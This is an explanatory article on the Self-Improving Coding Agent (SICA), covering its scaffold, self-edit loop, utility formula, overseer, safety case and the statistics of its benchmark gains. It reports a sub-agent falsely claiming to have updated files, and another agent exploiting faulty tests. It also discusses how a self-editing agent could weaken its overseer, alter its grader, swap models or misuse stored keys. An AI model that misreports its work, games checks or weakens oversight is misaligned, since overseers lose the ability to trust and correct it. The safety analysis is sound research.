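# The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA): how it rewrites its own code and what its results show

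## Background: coding agents, their scaffolds and the idea of self-editing

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) is a research system from the University of Bristol and the company iGent AI. It solves programming tasks, and between rounds of testing it rewrites its own source code. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, report that the share of tasks it solved rose from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test made of real problems in software projects. SICA's language model stayed the same, and only the ordinary program code around it changed.

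### From language model to coding agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. A coding agent gets those abilities from software that connects the model to a computer. This software sends the model a prompt with the task and a list of tools, such as one for opening files and one for running commands. If the model's reply requests a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model's output signals that the work is finished or the agent reaches a limit on time, money or length of text.

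In SICA, the model makes a tool call by writing the tool's name and inputs between an opening and a closing tag. The closing tag stops the model's output, and SICA's code then reads the name, looks up the matching tool and runs it. Robeyns and colleagues preferred tags to JSON, a common data format, because JSON needs extra marks around special characters, which is a nuisance when an input is an entire file.

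Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a typical run of its coding agent on a SWE-bench task. The agent first looked through the project's files, then wrote and ran a small script that reproduced the reported fault. It then changed the source code and ran the script again to check the repair. The run took 12 steps. Some other runs took more than 100, which can be expensive.

An agent consists of a base model and a scaffold. The base model is the language model that the agent calls. SICA mostly uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with OpenAI's o3-mini for one part that specialises in reasoning. The scaffold, which some writers call a harness, is the code around the model: the prompts, the tools, any sub-agents (helpers with a narrower job, which the main agent can call) and the loop that runs them.

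A small fix at Anthropic shows the difference between the base model and the scaffold. Claude sometimes gave the wrong location for a file after the agent had moved out of its starting directory, because it wrote the path relative to the wrong directory. Anthropic's engineers changed the editing tool, which is part of the scaffold, so that it accepted only full paths. The agent's performance improved without any change to the model.

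Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, use the same distinction to classify how agents can improve. Training changes the base model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In their account, this is slow but consolidates gains more stably. Changes to the scaffold, the only kind SICA makes, are typically faster and easier to undo. They can also improve performance considerably on their own. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), another survey, lists a system called Live-SWE-agent that went from 70.6% to 75.4% on SWE-bench Verified by creating new tools while it worked.

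### How the benchmarks work

SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of real projects. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They selected accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each human fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

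For each task, the agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the project from just before the fix. It has to produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests. To get any credit, the patch must pass all the tests that capture the issue and all the tests of existing behaviour (a median of 51 per task). The agent cannot see the tests, and Anthropic found that its model often treated a task as solved when it had failed. Some of those patches fixed only the symptom, while others solved the problem but did not match what the tests expected.

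Much of the work is finding the code that needs to change. The average issue is 195 words long and the average project has 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files, while the average human fix changes about 33 lines. An agent with poor tools for finding and editing files can spend most of its time and money before it reaches the fault. A better scaffold can therefore help a lot, even when the base model could already write the fix.

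Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were impossible to solve from the issue alone, for instance because the tests required a particular error message that the issue did not mention. OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks by hand (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*) and released the resulting set of 500 in August 2024. Many of these are small repairs, with 196 taking under 15 minutes to fix and only 45 taking more than an hour. A score on the set measures the whole agent, not only its language model, so the SWE-bench site keeps a separate "Bash Only" comparison for people who want to compare language models.

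The benchmark has lost credibility since the SICA experiments. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models see the tasks and their solutions in training, and recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI also reviewed the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Researchers still use it to evaluate self-improving agents. For example, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) reports results on 50 of its tasks and 60 from SWE-bench Pro.

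These faults probably distort SICA's absolute scores more than the improvement between versions. Every version called the same base models, so the first had access to the same memorised material as the last, though a faster scaffold could still use more of it within the time limit. Faulty tests lower the scores of all versions and limit how much later versions can improve.

SICA's other public coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench, has shorter and more self-contained problems. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) gathered 511 of them from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces. In the main type of task, the model reads a problem statement with a few example inputs and outputs, then writes a program that must pass hidden tests, about 17 per problem on average. The other three types are repairing a faulty program, predicting a program's output, and predicting the correct answer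 for a test input without seeing any program.

LiveCodeBench records each problem's release date, so testers can evaluate a model only on problems published after its training data ends. Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model's score fell sharply on LeetCode problems released after August 2023, which suggests that its training data included earlier ones. For an agent like SICA, the more important difference from SWE-bench is that a contest problem comes with no large project to search. Better navigation and editing tools therefore help less, and the score depends more on the base model's reasoning.

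### Why a coding agent can work on itself

A scaffold is a folder of program files. Improving it means finding the right file, changing it, running the program and checking that nothing else broke. SWE-bench tasks require the same kind of work. An agent that can do this work on somebody else's project can in principle do it on its own scaffold, whereas an agent for medical questions could become much better at medicine and still be unable to edit its own code. For this reason, Robeyns and colleagues expected the first truly self-improving agents to be coding agents. They also argue that people who design scaffolds by trial and error may explore only a small part of the possible designs.

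One weakness in this argument is that skill at fixing a reported fault may not carry over to improving a scaffold, where the agent must first work out for itself what is worth changing. Robeyns and colleagues name this as one of SICA's main difficulties. The agent struggled to come up with ideas that were both new and feasible, and a poor early idea tended to shape the later ones.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) had already run into the problem on a smaller scale in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They wrote a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of any given program and keeps the best one, then ran it on its own source code. The average result on a test problem improved over successive rounds with GPT-4 as the base model, but got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. They also pointed out that a version that does better on the tasks is not necessarily better at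 improving itself.

### The designs that came before SICA

SICA departs from an arrangement in which one agent improves other agents but not itself. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) used this arrangement in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, usually known as ADAS. Their meta-agent, the agent that makes the changes, looks at an archive of earlier designs and their scores, describes a new idea and writes it as a single Python function. It checks the design twice for novelty. The new agent, called the target agent, then attempts a set of tasks, and its code and score go into the archive for the next round. In a test on visual puzzles, the meta-agent ran on GPT-4 for 25 rounds, while the agents it designed ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. The designs improved, and on a reading test they beat agents designed by people by 13.6 points out of 100. But the meta-agent remained the same program throughout, and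 none of the agents it designed took over its job. SICA instead lets its best version so far make the next edit.

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had removed it too, with an agent that changes its own code in the computer's memory while it runs, including the part that decides on the changes. Robeyns and colleagues nevertheless believe that SICA was the first work to put a full coding agent into a self-improvement loop. They base this on the range of work SICA can do. Gödel Agent has special tools for changing small parts of itself, and Yin, Wang and colleagues tested it on reading, mathematics and science questions. The Self-Taught Optimizer worked on algorithmic puzzles. Unlike SICA, neither could take on an arbitrary software project.

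SICA was first in a narrower sense than the word suggests. Yin and colleagues had already described their agent as the first self-referential agent based on a language model, and Zelikman and colleagues had made a similar claim for code that improves itself. SICA added a general programming agent whose whole codebase was open to change, and a test on realistic software work.

### Publication and what the headline leaves open

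Robeyns and colleagues gave a talk on SICA at a workshop on self-improving models at ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in April 2025 and a revised version in May. The code is public under the permissive MIT licence, according to Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*, an index page that reproduces the project's documentation. The documentation includes an instruction to run SICA only inside a container, an isolated environment on the computer, because the agent can execute any command it writes.

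The same documentation describes the starting agent, which people wrote before any self-editing, as minimal and says it can "just about perform" the task of improving itself. It had no efficient tools for editing files. In the paper, Robeyns and colleagues call it sophisticated, citing its sub-agents and monitoring. Both descriptions can be true, but the lack of editing tools matters for the main result, because an agent that starts with an obvious handicap can gain a lot by removing it. Robeyns and colleagues make a similar point, writing that a five-minute limit per task may have lowered the first scores and that much of the early gain came from faster file editing and lower cost.

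The rise from 17% to 53% compares the starting score with the highest score of a single run, in which results fell as well as rose. It can count as evidence of something general only once it is clear which gains lasted and what produced them: better tools, better reasoning, or relief from a time limit that the experimenters had set. The largest claim about SICA is that it shows recursive self-improvement, in which a system's gains make it better at producing further gains. A higher score on coding tasks is not enough to settle that, because an agent can become better at fixing Python projects without becoming better at redesigning itself.

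## How SICA edits its own code

SICA uses the same code to solve benchmark tasks and to edit itself, so a better editing tool from one round can help it write the next version. How much these gains build on each other depends partly on what the first version could do and partly on how SICA chooses which version makes the next edit.

### The starting agent

People wrote version 0 and gave it few tools. It can open a file, which copies the contents into the text that the model reads, and close the file to free that space. It can also overwrite a file, run a shell command (anything a person could type into a terminal) and use a simple calculator. Other tools submit the final answer to a benchmark problem, return a sub-agent's result to the agent that called it, or let a sub-agent stop early. An archive analysis tool, which SICA needs only when it works on itself, gives summary statistics on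 earlier versions.

Overwriting a whole file is an inefficient way to make a small edit. To change one line in a 2,000-line file, the model has to write out all 2,000 lines again, unless it finds a way to make the change with a shell command. Rewriting the file is slow, uses many tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for), and gives the model more chances to make accidental changes.

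According to the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the starting agent also lacks "advanced reasoning structures" and developer tools that parse code. Robeyns and colleagues call the agent "sophisticated", a word that describes how it divides up its work better than it describes its tools.

A main agent receives the task. Its prompt describes it as a router and delegator, and by design it has no tools for substantive work. It can look at files and folders only so that it can give its three sub-agents good instructions.

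The coding sub-agent, which appears in the logs as "software developer", does most of the practical work. Its prompt lists the steps to follow in order: read the documentation, explore the relevant code, try small examples if they would help, make the smallest change that works, test the result from end to end and clean up. The problem-solving sub-agent has a shorter prompt, with instructions to find the simplest workable solution and check early. Both sub-agents and the main agent run on the second release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the coding sub-agent gets stuck on a difficult algorithm or mathematical problem, it can call the reasoning sub-agent, which runs on o3-mini.

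The division of labour lets SICA run without a person to answer its questions, because the main agent can ask a sub-agent instead. It also keeps the main agent's text short, which matters because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once and a single self-edit can take about an hour. Each sub-agent works in its own text, and the main agent keeps only the result, so it has to rely on what its sub-agents report.

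A log in the paper's appendix shows how the parts work together on a maths problem. The reasoning sub-agent devised a method, and the problem solver used it to reach an answer. The main agent then asked the coding sub-agent for a script to check that answer numerically. The script did not work properly at first, so the coding sub-agent called the reasoning sub-agent for help. Once repaired, the script gave a different answer from the problem solver's. The main agent asked the reasoning sub-agent about the discrepancy and, when it favoured the script's answer, submitted that one. The run took 134 seconds and cost $0.71. The log probably comes from a later version of SICA, because the coding sub-agent started a language server (a program that analyses code) and, according to the documentation, the starting agent lacked such integrations.

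### What the model reads

The model keeps no memory between calls, so SICA has to send everything the model needs each time. The text begins with a system prompt that sets out the agent's role and explains its tools and sub-agents. The next part, which Robeyns and colleagues call the core prompt, contains the task, the contents of any open files and a listing of the working directory. The rest is a running record of the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and any messages from the overseer, a monitoring process.

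This order saves money because model providers can reuse their computation for text they have already processed, but only up to the first point where the new text differs from the old. If SICA updated the view of an open file after every edit, the provider would have to reprocess everything from the change onward. The starting agent therefore adds each edit to the end of the text as a diff, a short list of the changed lines, and refreshes the file view only after several edits. In the first scoring, the provider reused stored computation for about a third of the agent's tokens. Robeyns and colleagues left SICA to write more sophisticated schemes itself.

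### One round, step by step

The algorithm takes a starting agent, a set of benchmarks and a number of rounds. In each round, a script runs the current version on all the benchmark tasks and stores its code and results in an archive. SICA then picks the highest-scoring version so far as the meta-agent and instructs it to look through the archive, identify an improvement and implement it. The changed code becomes the version tested in the next round.

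Robeyns and colleagues have the version with the best score so far edit its own code to produce the next version. A new version therefore need not descend from the one just before it. If version 3 has the best score and versions 4 and 5 turn out worse, version 3 writes all of versions 4, 5 and 6 from its own code. Version 6 then lacks whatever versions 4 and 5 added, unless version 3 finds it in the archive and writes it again. The versions are numbered in the order SICA wrote them, but their lines of descent form a tree.

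Any version in SICA's archive can become the editor if it scores well enough, whereas a good design in the ADAS archive could only serve as an example for later designs.

For each version, the archive holds a result for every problem, summary figures, step-by-step logs of the attempts and a record of the self-edit. This detail probably matters a good deal. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, a framework for systems that rewrite their own scaffolds, report that the search for improvements stalled near the starting level when the program proposing edits had only scores or short summaries. When the program could search full logs and earlier code, it could find faults that recurred across dozens of runs.

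The same detail makes it easier for SICA to adapt to its tests. The script scores every version on the same tasks, and the meta-agent can read how earlier versions failed them. According to the documentation, the starting agent has what it needs to "specialise itself to the distribution of benchmark tasks included". An editing tool written for these tasks may still be useful elsewhere, but scores on the same tasks cannot show whether it is.

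SICA has no step that rejects a bad edit. Shah and Kathrotia recommend a gate that accepts a change only if the new code runs and does no worse on separate validation tasks. In SICA, a version that scores badly still enters the archive, but it does not become the editor, so it usually wastes only one round. A version that scores well by luck can do more harm, because it remains the editor until another version beats its score. Other groups have since tried rules that give lower-scoring versions a chance to produce successors.

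As printed, the algorithm ends by returning the last version it wrote, without scoring it. This is probably a simplification. Anyone who wants the strongest agent from a run would take the best-scoring version from the archive.

### How SICA scores a version

The best version is the one with the highest utility, a number that combines accuracy, cost and speed. If the agent finishes a task in time, the formula is:

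utility = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / 10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300))

The agent's utility includes up to half a point for accuracy, which is scored from 0 to 1, and up to a quarter of a point each for low cost and speed. The credit for low cost falls to zero at $10, and the credit for speed falls to zero at 300 seconds. At 300 seconds, SICA also cancels the attempt and halves the utility. Robeyns and colleagues present the halving as partial credit for work the agent did before the cut-off.

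An agent that fails a task can score higher than one that solves it. Suppose an agent has a correct repair in place when it runs out of time, having spent $4. It gets 0.5 for accuracy, 0.15 for cost and nothing for speed, and the timeout penalty halves its total from 0.65 to 0.325. Another agent submits a wrong answer after 30 seconds, having spent $0.20. It gets nothing for accuracy, but 0.245 for cost and 0.225 for speed, for a total of 0.47.

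| Result | Cost | Time | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $0.20 | 30 s | 0.97 |
| Correct | $4 | 290 s | 0.658 |
| Wrong | $0.20 | 30 s | 0.47 |
| Correct, but timed out | $4 | 300 s | 0.325 |
| Wrong and timed out | $4 | 300 s | 0.075 |

The timeout rule alone causes this reversal. Among attempts that finish in time, a correct answer gets at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0.5. A correct answer that times out gets at most 0.375, even if it costs nothing. A wrong answer that costs $1 scores higher than that if it takes less than two minutes. The formula therefore favours versions that give up early on hard tasks, or that submit a doubtful answer just before the limit. It also strongly rewards any edit that brings slow but correct work under 300 seconds. The time limit probably lowered the accuracy of the early versions too.

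Robeyns and colleagues do not say how they combine a version's results on many tasks into one number. If they use a plain average, raising accuracy by one percentage point adds as much utility as saving 6 seconds or 20 cents per task. The starting agent took about 130 seconds per task, so halving this time would add about as much utility as solving an extra 11% of the tasks. The version with the highest utility is therefore not necessarily the most accurate, though many users would welcome a faster agent.

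SICA uses the utility only to choose the next editor and its starting code, not to update the model's weights as a reward in training would. A flaw in the formula can therefore misdirect the search, but it cannot train new behavior into the model.

The formula's most important omission for recursive self-improvement is a term for how well a version edits SICA. The version with the best benchmark results becomes the editor, although Zelikman and colleagues warned that it need not be the best editor. An archive of self-edits could in principle provide a direct measure, such as the average gain of the versions each editor produced. But with one new version per round, most editors would have only a few successors to judge them by.

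### One self-edit from start to finish

The paper's appendix includes the log of a self-edit that added a component named DiffSummarizer, which, judging by its name, condenses diffs. Robeyns and colleagues describe the log as typical of how SICA improves itself. The component does not appear in their list of edits from the main coding run, so the log may come from another run.

The main agent began by calling an archive explorer, another sub-agent with tools for studying earlier versions. The explorer compared versions and looked up the problems they had done best and worst on. It then read the project's documentation and a description of the current version, asked the reasoning sub-agent for advice twice, and returned one specific suggestion. This stage took 89 seconds and cost $1.21, plus $0.19 for the two reasoning calls.

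In its replies to both reasoning calls, the sub-agent first reported that it had updated two files, the change log and the description of the current version. The log shows no tool call in either case, so it seems neither file had changed. These apparently false reports did no harm, because the coding sub-agent updated both files later, but they matter because SICA's agents depend on each other's reports.

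The main agent passed the suggestion to the coding sub-agent, which read the documentation and the existing code for handling diffs, then wrote the new component and tests. The first test run in the log, about four and a half minutes into the self-edit, exposed a mistake in one of the tests. All the tests passed about 90 seconds later, and the sub-agent recorded the change in the project's files. Its work took 331 seconds and cost $4.34, about two-thirds of the total.

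At this stage, the coding sub-agent changed files with a tool called "diff_patch_edit", which replaces only part of a file. The starting agent had no such tool, so SICA had almost certainly written it in an earlier round. This bears directly on the question of recursive self-improvement, because a product of one self-edit helped to carry out another. The log doesn't show whether the tool made the new component better or only quicker to write.

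Finally, the main agent called a second coding sub-agent to check the component independently. This sub-agent tried twice to run the new version of the whole agent. The first attempt hit an error, and the second failed after 120 seconds. It then tested the component by itself with a short script, which worked. The check took 167 seconds and cost $0.39. The main agent accepted the result and finished after 617 seconds. The calls in the log cost about $6.42 in total.

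The last stage was a rather weak check, although Robeyns and colleagues describe it as independent and say it passed after an initial problem. The same base model wrote the component, the tests and the script that confirmed them. The script showed that the component ran, but the test of the whole agent never succeeded. SICA can't tell whether an edit has helped or has broken something else until it scores the new version on the benchmarks.

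Scoring also accounts for most of the cost. The main run used at least 100 tasks per round, and the starting agent spent an average of $1.91 on each, so scoring it once cost at least $191. An edit like this one costs a few per cent of that.

### The overseer

An agent that works alone for up to an hour can waste much of that time, for instance by repeating a failed command. To catch this, SICA runs a second model process, the overseer, alongside the agent. The overseer periodically checks whether the agent is making progress, repeating itself or drifting from its task.

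The overseer receives a tree of all agent and sub-agent calls so far, with the messages and tool results from each. It can therefore detect when a sub-agent is repeating an earlier one's work, which the sub-agent could not tell from its own context. The overseer responds by filling in a fixed set of fields. These record whether the agent is making progress and whether it is looping, and they can include a message to any running agent, an order to cancel one, and notes for the next check. The overseer can also set the delay before that check.

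The overseer cancels an agent only as a last resort, because a replacement usually has to start again from the beginning. Its prompt requires it to give at least one warning first and to explain the cancellation to the agent that called the cancelled one. In the paper's example, a coding sub-agent kept looping while it tried to install a program and ignored a warning. The overseer cancelled it and suggested that the calling agent start another one with clearer instructions.

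One rule applies only to self-edits. If the agent tries out a new tool from within its own running program, the overseer must immediately tell it to start the new version as a separate program or write a test script. This is probably because changing SICA's files does not change the copy that is already running, so a test from inside that copy would still use the old code. *Gödel Agent*, an earlier system, changes its own code in memory while it runs and does not separate the version making the edits from the edited version.

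The overseer's published instructions cover wasted effort, lack of progress and departures from the task. They do not mention tampering with benchmarks, hiding actions or interfering with the overseer itself. The overseer would need different instructions to serve as a safety measure, and Robeyns and colleagues point out that a user can prompt it to cancel an agent for other kinds of behaviour.

### The safety case and its limits

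Robeyns and colleagues argue that a system like SICA carries less risk than one that also retrains its own model. SICA changes only its scaffold, and their second experiment, on maths and science questions, suggests limits to what this can achieve. They write that monitoring alone would be clearly inadequate for a system that also updated its weights.

SICA's main safeguard is a web page that displays every event in a run as it happens. A person can click on each event to read the model's reasoning or follow a sub-agent's work. The overseer adds an automatic check and can use a different language model from the agent. Robeyns and colleagues also argue that fixed weights make it difficult, though not impossible, for a model to hide messages in its written reasoning. This seems right, since SICA has no training process that could gradually teach the model a secret code. But fixed weights do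 not prevent ordinary false statements like the two in the DiffSummarizer log, which a busy reader could easily miss even though they are visible.

They also suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks, so that each version has to pass them before it can edit the next one. In their experiments, the benchmarks measured only capabilities. Passing the safety tests would have to be a separate condition for becoming the editor, because if the tests only counted towards the average utility, a version could make up for a poor result by working faster. Even then, the meta-agent could read the results in the archive, and might write an edit that passed the tests without making the agent any safer.

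The biggest weakness in the safety case is that SICA can edit its own safeguards. Robeyns and colleagues write that the tools, sub-agents and oversight mechanisms were all "amenable to self-improvement". The file listing on Ecosyste.ms supports this, since the folder that contains the agent's code also contains the overseer, the web page people use to follow a run, and the benchmarks. The script that runs the loop is outside that folder. The listing doesn't show whether the script scores a new version with the original benchmark code or with the new version's own copy. If it uses the new version's copy, that version could change how SICA grades it.

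The agent's folder also contains the settings file that determines which language models SICA uses. A self-edit could therefore switch to a stronger model and raise the scores without improving the scaffold. None of the edits that Robeyns and colleagues list for the main run changed the models or the overseer, but the design still allows a self-edit to switch models.

SICA could make an edit that weakens its overseer without intending to escape control. The overseer uses a language model, which costs money, and its interventions can take up an agent's time. If its calls count towards the cost of a task, a version that ran the overseer less often would gain a little utility, and the selection rule would treat this saving like any other.

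SICA runs in a container, which limits accidental damage to the user's files. However, the setup instructions tell the user to put their access keys for the model providers inside the container, so the agent could in principle read the keys and use them to spend money that the normal accounting would not include.

More recent work puts the safeguards out of the agent's reach. Shah and Kathrotia advise developers to keep grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's isolated environment, so that the agent cannot alter the grader or invent results. The self-improving research agent in *Infinity Machine* (2026) follows this approach by running its graders in separate containers. The network is off by default, and the agent never has access to the grading code or any access keys. If a self-edit brings an unusually large gain, the system holds it for review before applying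 it. Under that rule, a jump in SICA's scores would have been a reason to stop and check the tests for faults.

*Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that turns problems from its everyday work into changes to its own code. The system keeps the authority to approve changes separate from the code being changed. However, the reviewers are also language models, and the paper acknowledges that they can share the agent's blind spots. The same objection applies to the second coding sub-agent in SICA's self-edit, which ran on the same model as the first.

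A grader outside the agent can still be wrong. In the *Infinity Machine* project, people wrote the tests and the agent could not read them, but two tests had faults that the agent could exploit for a full round before anyone fixed them.

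## The main run: fifteen rounds on coding tasks

The rise from 17% to 53% comes from a single run in which SICA edited itself 15 times. Robeyns and colleagues scored all 16 versions, including the starting agent. The run cost about $7,000 in model fees.

### The four tests

Robeyns and colleagues drew 50 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from LiveCodeBench. They used the same tasks in every round, so a later version could not score higher just because it got an easier set.

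The main run also used two custom tests of skills that a coding agent needs for larger jobs. SICA curated both, with people prompting it manually.

One of these tests measures file editing. Each task uses a SWE-bench project and two consecutive commits (saved states of the project) between which a file changed. The change had to be more than trivial but less than a complete rewrite. The agent gets the project as it stood at the earlier commit and is told to make the file match the later one. Its score depends on how close it comes. Since the target is fixed in advance, the agent does not have to work out what to change, so the test mostly measures how quickly and exactly it can make a known edit.

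The other home-made test measures navigation, the ability to find where a program defines a symbol, such as a function name. The agent sees one place where a Python project uses the symbol and must return the file, line and column of its definition. Scores were low throughout, which Robeyns and colleagues blame on poor data. For example, some symbols belonged to external libraries that were missing from the test environment. No version of the agent could have found those definitions, so a score of 0.40 may be closer to the maximum than it looks.

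Judging by the total bill, the home-made tests together probably had about as many tasks as the public ones. The average cost per task, added up over the 16 scorings, is about $32, so scoring 200 tasks each time would have cost about $6,500. The 15 self-edits, at roughly $6 each, would add only about $100.

### Which gains lasted

The table shows nine of the 16 sets of results. Cost, time and tokens are averages over the tasks in all four tests.

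| Round | File editing | Symbol finding | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Cost | Time | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.65 | $1.91 | 130 s | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.64 | $1.84 | 127 s | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.54 | $2.70 | 148 s | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.64 | $2.21 | 134 s | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.61 | $2.03 | 126 s | 0.27 |
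| 12 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.64 | $1.58 | 104 s | 0.26 |
| 13 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.61 | $1.66 | 113 s | 0.29 |
| 14 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.67 | $2.20 | 117 s | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.71 | $1.70 | 115 s | 0.30 |

The SWE-bench score rose in steps, averaging about 0.18 in rounds 0 to 3, 0.33 in rounds 4 to 8 and 0.45 in rounds 9 to 12. It fell to 0.27 in round 13, then reached the two highest scores of the run, 0.53 and 0.51. Every version from round 4 onwards beat all four earlier ones, so the improvement does not depend on one lucky result. The seven versions from round 9 onwards averaged 0.45, which is 27 percentage points above the first four but a smaller improvement than the headline gain.

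The average symbol-finding score rose modestly, from 0.32 in rounds 0 to 8 to 0.39 afterwards. The change came in round 9, when SICA added a tool that locates definitions by analysing the structure of Python code. The SWE-bench score rose from 0.27 to 0.47 in the same round, and Robeyns and colleagues believe the tool helped there too. This is plausible because much of a SWE-bench task consists of finding the right code. But the two scores are not closely correlated. Version 14, which scored best on SWE-bench, was no better at finding symbols than the starting agent.

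File editing had less room to improve. The starting agent already scored 0.82, since even a clumsy method can produce the right file. The score peaked at 0.96 in round 6 and ended at 0.91, with no upward trend in the second half of the run.

On LiveCodeBench, the score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 in round 4 and ended at 0.71. The first four versions averaged 0.62 and the last four 0.66. Robeyns and colleagues describe the improvement as subtle. One would expect a small effect on problems that depend mainly on the base model's reasoning.

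Between the first and last rounds, the average cost fell by 11% and the average time by 12%, while the number of tokens rose by 25%. Cost probably fell despite the extra tokens because the later versions read more and wrote less. Providers charge less for text that a model reads than for text it writes, and SICA's new editing tools avoided rewriting whole files. The provider also reused slightly more of its earlier computation, 36% instead of 33%, but that change is too small to explain the lower cost.

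### Half a task

A score of 0.17 on 50 tasks corresponds to 8.5 tasks. SWE-bench gives a patch full credit or none, so 50 tasks with one attempt each should produce only even percentages, such as 16% or 18%. But 15 of the 32 scores on the two public benchmarks are odd percentages, too many to be an isolated misprint.

Robeyns and colleagues do not explain the halves. SICA's code may give half credit for a correct answer when the agent runs out of time. In the published formula, however, a timeout halves only the attempt's utility, and the table is supposed to show accuracy. Alternatively, a few tasks may have failed to run and been left out of the count. Eight successes out of 47 would give 17%, and 25 out of 47 would give 53%. Anyone with access to the benchmark code could check the half-credit explanation.

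The meaning of the headline result depends on whether late but correct answers earned half credit. If they did, the starting agent could have solved between 9 and 17 of its 50 tasks. Version 14 must have solved at least 27. In the least favourable case, SICA learned to solve only ten more tasks, a gain of 20 points, and the rest of the rise came from finishing on time.

### How much could be chance

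*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the noise in scores like these into data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of tasks, since a different 50 might have been easier or harder. Prediction noise comes from the agent, which can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

A simple calculation covers both. It treats the scores of two versions as independent samples of 50 tasks and estimates the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in their difference:

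standard error = √(0.17 × 0.83 / 50 + 0.53 × 0.47 / 50) ≈ 0.088

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured gain. For the 36-point gain on SWE-bench, the interval runs from about 19 to 53 points, so the true gain is almost certainly above zero, but its size is very uncertain. For the 6-point gain on LiveCodeBench, the interval runs from about −12 to 24 points, so those scores are compatible with a moderate improvement, no change or a moderate loss.

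This formula relies on the central limit theorem, a result about averages that becomes accurate only with enough data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using it on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain a model's true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Aitchison also co-wrote the SICA paper, whose table for the main run has no error bars.

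Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that starts by treating every true accuracy as equally likely, then updates on the results. Applied to SICA, it gives an interval of about 17 to 51 points for SWE-bench, close to the simple interval. For LiveCodeBench, it gives a probability of about 74% that version 15 is really better than version 0. This is weak support for an improvement, and it does not account for the other uncertainties in the run.

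For a single version, the same authors recommend the Wilson interval, a formula that is more accurate on small samples. It puts the best version's true SWE-bench accuracy between about 40% and 66%. Comparing SICA's 53% with another agent's score on all 500 tasks therefore has little value unless the gap is very large.

#### Why results for each task would help

The simple calculation doesn't account for the fact that all the versions attempted the same tasks. Tasks that are hard for every version or easy for every version add noise to each score but hardly any to the difference between two scores. A paired comparison removes that noise by using only the tasks where the outcome changed.

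Suppose version 14 solved 20 SWE-bench tasks that version 0 had failed, and failed two that version 0 had solved. The net gain would be 18 tasks, or 36 percentage points, and the interval would shrink to about 21 to 51 points. If version 14 had gained 18 tasks and lost none, the interval would be 23 to 49 points.

The published LiveCodeBench gain amounts to three tasks, which is not clear evidence of progress, whichever tasks were gained and lost. The evidence would be strongest if version 15 solved three new tasks and still solved all the earlier ones. Even then, if gains and losses were equally likely, all three changes would go the same way one time in four. The evidence would be weaker if the version gained nine tasks and lost six.

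*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises researchers who compare models to report paired, question-level differences with their standard errors. SICA's code saves a result for every problem, so this calculation would have required no new experiments. Averaging several attempts at each task before pairing the results would make even smaller differences detectable. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, controlled experiments that use both averaging and pairing can detect differences several times smaller.

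#### The same agent, scored twice

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an unchanged agent's score varies from run to run. They combined three language models, two scaffolds and two randomness settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

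The differences begin early in an attempt. In one example, two attempts at the same task were identical for 93 tokens, then phrased the next step differently. One searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task. This happened even though the researchers had used the model's least random setting.

With 50 tasks instead of 500, this kind of noise should be about three times as large, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. The median of 1.5 points becomes about 4.7 for a single score and 6.7 for the difference between two. SICA's noise may be greater, since its five-minute limit makes the result depend on how fast the model provider responds. A gain of 36 points is still far outside this range, but most changes from one round to the next are within it. The scores in rounds 4 to 8 ranged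 from 0.27 to 0.38, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Noise alone could produce that pattern, so those scores are almost no evidence of which of the five edits helped.

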